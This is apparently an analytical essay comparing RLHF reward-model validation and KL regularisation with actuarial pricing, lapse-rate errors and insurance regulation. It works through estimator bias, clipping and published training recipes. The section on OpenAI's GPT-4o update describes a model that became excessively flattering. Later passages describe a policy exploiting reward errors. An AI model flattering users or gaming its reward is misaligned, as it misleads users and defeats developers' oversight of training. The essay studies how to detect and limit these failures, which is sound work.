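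A developer can base a reward model's safety margin on its measured error. For example, expert labels might suggest that the model overrates unsafe responses by 0.5β, with a standard error of 0.2β. The developer then subtracts 0.9β, the estimate plus two standard errors, from the score of every response that a safety detector flags. This also cuts the odds of a good response flagged by mistake by 59% relative to good responses that the detector does not flag. Several such margins together can be excessive, as the Actuarial Standards Board warns about cautious assumptions in general. A developer who clips the scores, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and also halves the KL budget may end up with a policy that differs little from the reference policy.

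### Lapse rates in long-term care insurance

Long-term care insurance, sold in the United States since the 1970s, pays for nursing homes and help at home in old age. Many customers buy it at around 60 and claim about twenty years later. A customer who stops paying, or lapses, usually loses the cover, and the insurer keeps the accumulated premiums. An actuary who assumes more lapses therefore sets a lower premium.

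Early insurers had almost no experience with the product and borrowed assumptions from other kinds of policy. They commonly assumed that, in the long run, about 5% of customers would let their policies lapse each year. The true figure was nearer 1%, because customers valued the cover.

Because the difference compounds, 36% of customers remain after twenty years at a 5% lapse rate and 82% at 1%, leaving deaths aside. Suppose each remaining customer costs the insurer $100,000 at the end of the twenty years, and premiums earn 5% interest. The break-even annual premium is about $1,490 at a 5% lapse rate and $2,550 at 1%, so an insurer that assumed 5% when the actual rate was 1% would have had to charge 71% more to break even.

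Insurers responded by repeatedly raising premiums for existing customers, often steeply. Penn Treaty, a specialist in this cover, went into liquidation in 2017. In January 2018 General Electric, which had reinsured many such policies, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion on its old insurance business and said it would add about $15 billion to reserves over seven years. Lapse rates were only one cause of these losses. Interest rates had also fallen, and customers lived longer and stayed in care longer than insurers had expected.

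Comparing predicted with actual lapses could have caught this error long before the claims arrived. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies that are past their first few years, when lapses are higher. At a 5% rate, it expects 500 lapses a year, with a standard deviation of 22. If only 100 policies lapse, one year of records is enough to reject the assumption. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 now tells actuaries who reuse a model to check, where practical, that its old inputs are still appropriate, and mentions comparison with emerging experience as one way to do so.

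A margin might have made matters worse by raising the assumed lapse rate. A high lapse assumption is cautious for many insurance products, because the insurer loses money when a customer leaves before it has recovered the cost of the sale. For long-term care, the cautious assumption is a low one. Insurers also had an incentive to accept a low premium, since it sells policies. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that the users of a model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them.

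Reward models have quantities analogous to the lapse rate. The harm from flattery may take months of use to appear, but developers can measure the share of responses that agree with a user's false belief as soon as training starts to change the policy. A developer who records a forecast of that share before training can check the forecast the same week.

### What developers report

The most informative account from a developer is OpenAI's May 2025 review of a failed update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 25, and users soon found it excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to the review, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

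The new model did well in offline evaluations, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because the evaluation and trial results were good. In SR 11-7's terms, the testers had the competence to challenge the model but lacked the influence. The user trial did test outcomes, but it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI committed to letting concerns about behaviour block future launches even when the metrics are good.

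The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 that it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This is a stated range of use, but training steps are hard to carry over to another run, and a limit in nats would transfer better. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, described in its 2025 report on Kimi K2 a model that judges the policy's open-ended answers and keeps learning from tasks with checkable results as the policy changes. That resembles continuous recalibration, but accuracy on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones.

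These accounts describe useful parts of a validation process, but they do not give how far the policy can move before new human labels stop matching the reward model's score, which is probably the first figure a bank's validator would ask for.

### Paperwork, access and missing ground truth

Bankers have long complained that validation turns into paperwork, and regulators have partly agreed. In a bulletin for community banks, the OCC (2025) stated that its guidance does not require annual validation and that it would not fault a bank solely for how often it validates. The complaint is reasonable about inventories and forms, which a firm can complete without learning anything, but much weaker about back-tests, which produce a number that can be wrong. The OpenAI case suggests that adding more tests of the same kind is not enough. If a developer adopts only one of these practices, it should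 be collecting fresh labels on the trained policy's responses and having them read by someone who can stop the run.

Lack of access is a more serious obstacle for outsiders. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to monitor a purchased model's results. The Actuarial Standards Board requires actuaries to disclose how far they rely on a model whose workings they cannot examine. Outsiders can learn much from outputs alone. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results, but they were testing finished policies. To find the KL range of a reward model, a validator needs its scores, several checkpoints from training, and the probabilities that each checkpoint and the reference policy assign to each response. None of this requires the model's weights, so a developer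 could share it with an outside validator under a confidentiality agreement.

The hardest objection is that there may be nothing to validate against. Insurers face a version of this problem. Solvency II sets the capital requirement at a loss expected once in 200 years, and twenty years of records have a 90% chance of containing no such loss. If the model is wrong and the loss occurs once in 50 years, the chance is still 67%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the model is right, and insurers depend on testing the parts of the model for which they have data.

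Validation can miss errors in the labels used to train a reward model. If the annotators favoured flattery, a reward model that favours it too will appear accurate when validated against labels from similar annotators. Using independent staff or a larger sample does not correct this. The developer needs labels from other sources, such as questions with known answers, experts with time to check the facts, or users' later judgment of whether the advice worked. Each source covers only some of the tasks people use language models for.

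There will still be some tasks that nobody can grade reliably. When banks have a similar problem, with too little data to validate a model before using it, the Federal Reserve and OCC tell them to document the problem, report it to users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. For a reward model, the obvious control is a large β on those prompts, which keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, whose behavior the developer has had time to observe.

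## Where a trained policy differs from an insurance price

A large β keeps a policy close to the reference policy only if training applies the KL penalty as the formula assumes. The comparison with insurance depends on this condition and on how people use the tilted distribution, whether outcomes are later observed, who bears the losses, and what the score measures.

### Training may miss the exact tilt

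The exact KL divergence is an average over every possible response, so training programs must estimate it from samples. Let u be a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Two common estimates are K1 = −ln u and K3 = u − 1 − ln u. Both are right on average, and K3 varies less. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, which the training program differentiates and reduces. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of estimate and placement by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics.

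| Estimate and place | Gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the reward also gave better models than the biased versions. K1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, popularized the use of K3 in the loss. At each token, K3's average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). If responses are one token long, training settles where each response's reference probability is multiplied by the weight β/(c − r), with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example with β = 1.44, the best response then gets 37% of the probability instead of 27%. With the misleading judge that overrates 1% of outputs, 80% of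 outputs are bad at β = 0.2, compared with 60% under the exact tilt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects the bias by multiplying K3 by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it.

Even exact gradients may not lead to the tilt in a reasonable time. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, drives that response's probability almost to zero while the average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back only after this collapse, but resetting the reference model prevents the collapse. This is a worst case, but best-of-n sampling from the base model would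 find the best response within a few draws.

A policy can also be far from the tilt even when its objective is nearly maximal. The objective falls short of its maximum by β times the policy's KL divergence from the tilt, so at β = 0.0001, a shortfall of 0.001 means a divergence of 10 nats.

### Clipping the KL term

Some developers also clip each response's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), to between −τ and τ, because rare extreme values can destabilize training. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, compare the objective that a developer measures on a sample with the one the developer wants, which uses the true reward and the exact KL divergence. For rewards between 0 and 1, n prompts and m responses per prompt, the gap is at most the sum of three errors, with probability 1 − δ:

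- a sampling error of (1 + 2βτ) × a, where a = (1 + 1/√m) √(ln(4/δ)/(2n))
- a reward shift error, which is the bound behind the chi-squared penalty: the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times C, the root-mean-square weight relative to that distribution
- a clipping error of β times the average amount by which the size of the log-ratio exceeds τ.

Using more prompts and responses reduces only the sampling error. Lowering τ also reduces the sampling error but raises the clipping error. The bound is tightest when the developer clips a fraction 2a of responses, which is 4.4% with 10,000 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence.

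In the misleading judge example, if we rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, β = 0.1 gives the policy with 60% bad outputs. The best τ is then 4.1, with a sampling error of 0.04 and no clipping error. Lowering τ to 2 adds a clipping error of 0.13. The reward shift error is 0.60 in both cases, so most of the error would remain even with better KL estimates. With a normal score and a reward model trained on the reference policy's outputs, C equals exp(KL). A root-mean-square error of 0.1 then makes the bound exceed the whole range of rewards once the KL divergence passes 2.3 nats.

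Clipping also changes which policy is best, because the penalty on a response stops rising once its log-ratio passes τ. If the developer clips the log-ratio at 5, the best policy gives half its probability to the one-in-a-million output that scores 30 when β is 6.4. Without clipping, β would have to fall to about 2.2 for that to happen.

### Which recipes keep the penalty

Published training methods differ on whether to include the KL term. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examines 13 technical reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Four describe removing the term. The other nine models may not all have kept it, since some reports give little detail. TRL, an open-source training library, omits it by default.

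Papers give different reasons for removing the KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice, says that it allows freer updates, and reports no over-optimization or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, cites a lack of memory, since a reference model would not fit on the two processors available.

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the KL penalty but varied its strength by domain, because a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Kimi K2 has no separate KL term in its objective. It uses the squared loss from an earlier Kimi model, and that loss already contains the KL term on average, according to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026). Among smaller models, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) lists Open-RS3 as keeping the penalty, and ProRL v2 and STILL-3 as keeping it with reference resets.

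*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model whose first training stage used β = 0.0001 and a new reference every 400 steps, and whose second stage used no KL penalty. The exact tilt at that β would multiply a response's odds by e^10,000 for each extra point of reward. That is practically the same as keeping only the highest-scoring responses, so the number of training steps matters far more than β.

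*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses no reward in its last training stage. It trains the final model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialist models trained earlier. For a single prompt and weights that sum to one, the optimum is the normalized weighted geometric mean of the specialists' distributions. If every specialist were an exact tilt of one reference policy, the optimum would also be a tilt of that policy, with a weighted sum of their scores. But each specialist was fine-tuned separately before reinforcement learning, so they don't share a reference policy.

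Many of these recipes are for reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer, so they are weak evidence that a developer can safely drop the penalty when the score is a learned model of human preferences.

Without a KL penalty, there is no β and so no tilting strength to choose. The formulas for the exact tilt's average reward, its regret and the reward error that would cause a 5% failure rate no longer describe the trained policy. Limits that apply to every policy remain valid. For example, raising a failure rate from 1% to 5% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.041 nats from the starting model. A developer who saves the starting model can measure the trained policy's divergence from it even if training never penalized that divergence.

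### A price that changes who buys

An insurer's tilt does not itself change the claims, but customers can respond to the resulting price. In adverse selection, people who expect to claim more than the premium allows for are more likely to buy.

Suppose an insurer charges €400 to two equally large groups whose expected claims are €300 and €500 per person. If the chance of buying doubles with each extra €100 of expected claims, the second group buys four times as many policies. Expected claims then average €460 per policy, so the insurer loses an average of €60 on each. Its customers are an exponential tilt of the population, with the pricing error as the score. This tilt changes which policies are sold, just as RLHF changes which responses are produced, and both give more weight to the model's errors, which are underpriced customers in insurance and overrated responses in RLHF. Raising the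 premium to €460 may not solve the problem, because more low-risk customers would leave.

Adverse selection changes the mix of customers, much as an exact tilt changes the mix of outputs the reference policy already produces. Moral hazard changes behaviour, as when insured drivers take less care. Training resembles moral hazard when the policy develops an exploit that was almost absent from the reference policy's outputs. The distinction is less clear for language models, because the reference policy gives nearly every text some probability. Adverse selection is the closer comparison for an exact tilt, and moral hazard is closer for long training runs that move far from the reference policy.

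Insurers limit moral hazard with deductibles, which leave part of each loss with the customer. A policy in training bears no losses, so random audits are a better model. Suppose an exploit earns one extra point of reward and experts check 5% of responses. Even if they recognize every exploit they check, the penalty has to be at least 20 points to cancel the average gain from exploiting. Rare, large penalties also make training noisier.

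The lessons about score errors transfer to RLHF, and adverse selection is a better source for them than premium setting. The actuarial link between tilting strength and caution does not transfer, because a larger h makes an insurer's price more cautious, while a larger 1/β makes an RLHF policy depend more on the reward model. A developer who set 1/β by Bühlmann's ruin formula, h = |ln ε|/R₀, would therefore rely more on the reward model when they had less tolerance for failure. The formula fits the pessimistic reward better, since a stronger tilt there gives more weight to low scores.

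### Outcomes that may never arrive

An actuary can eventually compare premiums with claim payments, even though some liability claims take decades to arrive. The true reward of a response, however, may never be known. Calculating the reward shift error in Tang and colleagues' bound requires knowing the reward model's error against the true reward, which they say developers typically cannot observe from preference labels.

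Tasks with checkable answers are an exception, because the outcome can be known within seconds. The checks become less certain as the problems get harder. In its early stages, *Ring-Zero* used fixed rules to compare the model's answers with reference answers. Later problems allowed several valid forms of answer, so it switched to a language model as judge.

Credibility theory and back-testing do not help when no outcomes are observed. The credibility weight is then zero, and more preference comparisons do not raise it if annotators are judging something other than the true reward, such as how convincing an answer sounds.

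A developer can still estimate C from the probabilities that the two policies assign, which gives a limit on how much the tilt can magnify errors. The developer can also still run a reverse stress test, but neither calculation can show whether the error exists.

### One error in every conversation

Pooling independent policies evens out random variation in claims, but the total effect of an error in the actuary's model grows with the number of policies. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies like the one that pays €0, €1,000 or €2,000 expects total claims of €4 million, with a standard deviation of about €66,000. If the actuary has underestimated the expected claim by €40 per policy, the expected total is too low by €400,000. With 100,000 policies, it is too low by €4 million.

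A reward model's errors are shared across conversations, because every conversation uses the policy they shaped. If the policy fails once in 10,000 conversations and handles 10 million a day, about 1,000 fail each day. Pooling makes that number predictable, with a standard deviation of about 32, but does not lower it.

Errors in the reward stop cancelling once training favors high-reward responses, even if the errors are independent from one response to the next. If they are normal with mean zero and variance s², and unrelated to true quality, the reward overstates the quality of an exactly tilted policy's responses by hs² on average. With h = 2 and s = 0.5, this is half a point, and averaging over more conversations does not reduce it.

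Bühlmann showed that a larger portfolio needs a smaller loading per policy, because the standard deviation of total claims grows with the square root of the number of policies. This result does not apply to a trained model, because the harm from an error shared across conversations grows in proportion to the number of conversations. Serving more users therefore gives a developer no reason to accept more risk in each conversation.

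Capital also protects an insurer. The insurer promises money and can pay it from its reserve. A developer can give refunds or pay damages, but money does not undo the harm from a wrong medication dose.

Limits on exposure do carry over. Insurers restrict how many policies they sell in one earthquake zone, and a developer can release a trained policy to a few users first. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, reviewers have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. About 300 failures will have occurred by then if they read 1% of all conversations, compared with about 30 if they read 10% during a small initial release.

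The developer has one advantage over an insurer, who cannot prevent an earthquake. Correcting the reward model and retraining can remove a fault from all later conversations.

### Money and text

Insurers can add losses from fire and theft because both are amounts of money. A reward has to combine accuracy, tone, safety and other qualities, and no market determines how to weight them.

The rule for combining scores matters even when there are only two. Ring-Zero's reward gives one point for a correct answer and one for the correct format, while Aryabhata 2's reward multiplies an accuracy score by a format score. A wrong answer in the correct format earns one point under the additive rule but nothing under the multiplicative rule if its accuracy score is zero. At β = 0.5, an exact tilt on the sum multiplies the odds of that answer relative to a wrong answer in the wrong format by 7.4, whereas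 a tilt on the product leaves those odds unchanged.

Training on a single reward can also produce a policy that underrepresents minority preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, so that the difference in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the exact tilt gives A 70% of the time at β = 1 but 99.98% at β = 0.1. If the reference policy already gives A 90% of the time, the tilt gives A 95% of the time even at β = 1.

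Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied responses to make the policy's probabilities match people's preferences. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the trained model and the preferences in the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. *Alignment as Distribution Learning* (2025) objects more broadly to an objective in which only the KL penalty keeps the policy from always giving the same response. It proposes treating preferences as evidence about an ideal language model and training the policy to imitate that model.

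Matching how often an answer appears to the share of annotators who prefer it makes sense for a question such as which drink to suggest. It would be a mistake for a factual question, because a false answer that 30% of annotators prefer should not appear 30% of the time.

DeepSeek-V4's training no longer uses conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained also scores responses, using a rubric that can state several criteria separately. But GRPO still needs one number for each response, and because the judge is the same network as the policy, it may share the policy's mistakes.

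The mathematics of tilting is the same for text as for money, but a total reward lacks the clear meaning of a total loss, and a gain in tone can hide a decline in accuracy. A developer can avoid part of this problem by running separate back-tests and reverse stress tests for each serious kind of failure, much as an insurer keeps separate accounts for fire and theft. For example, a developer can test for dangerous medical advice without deciding how much politeness should count.
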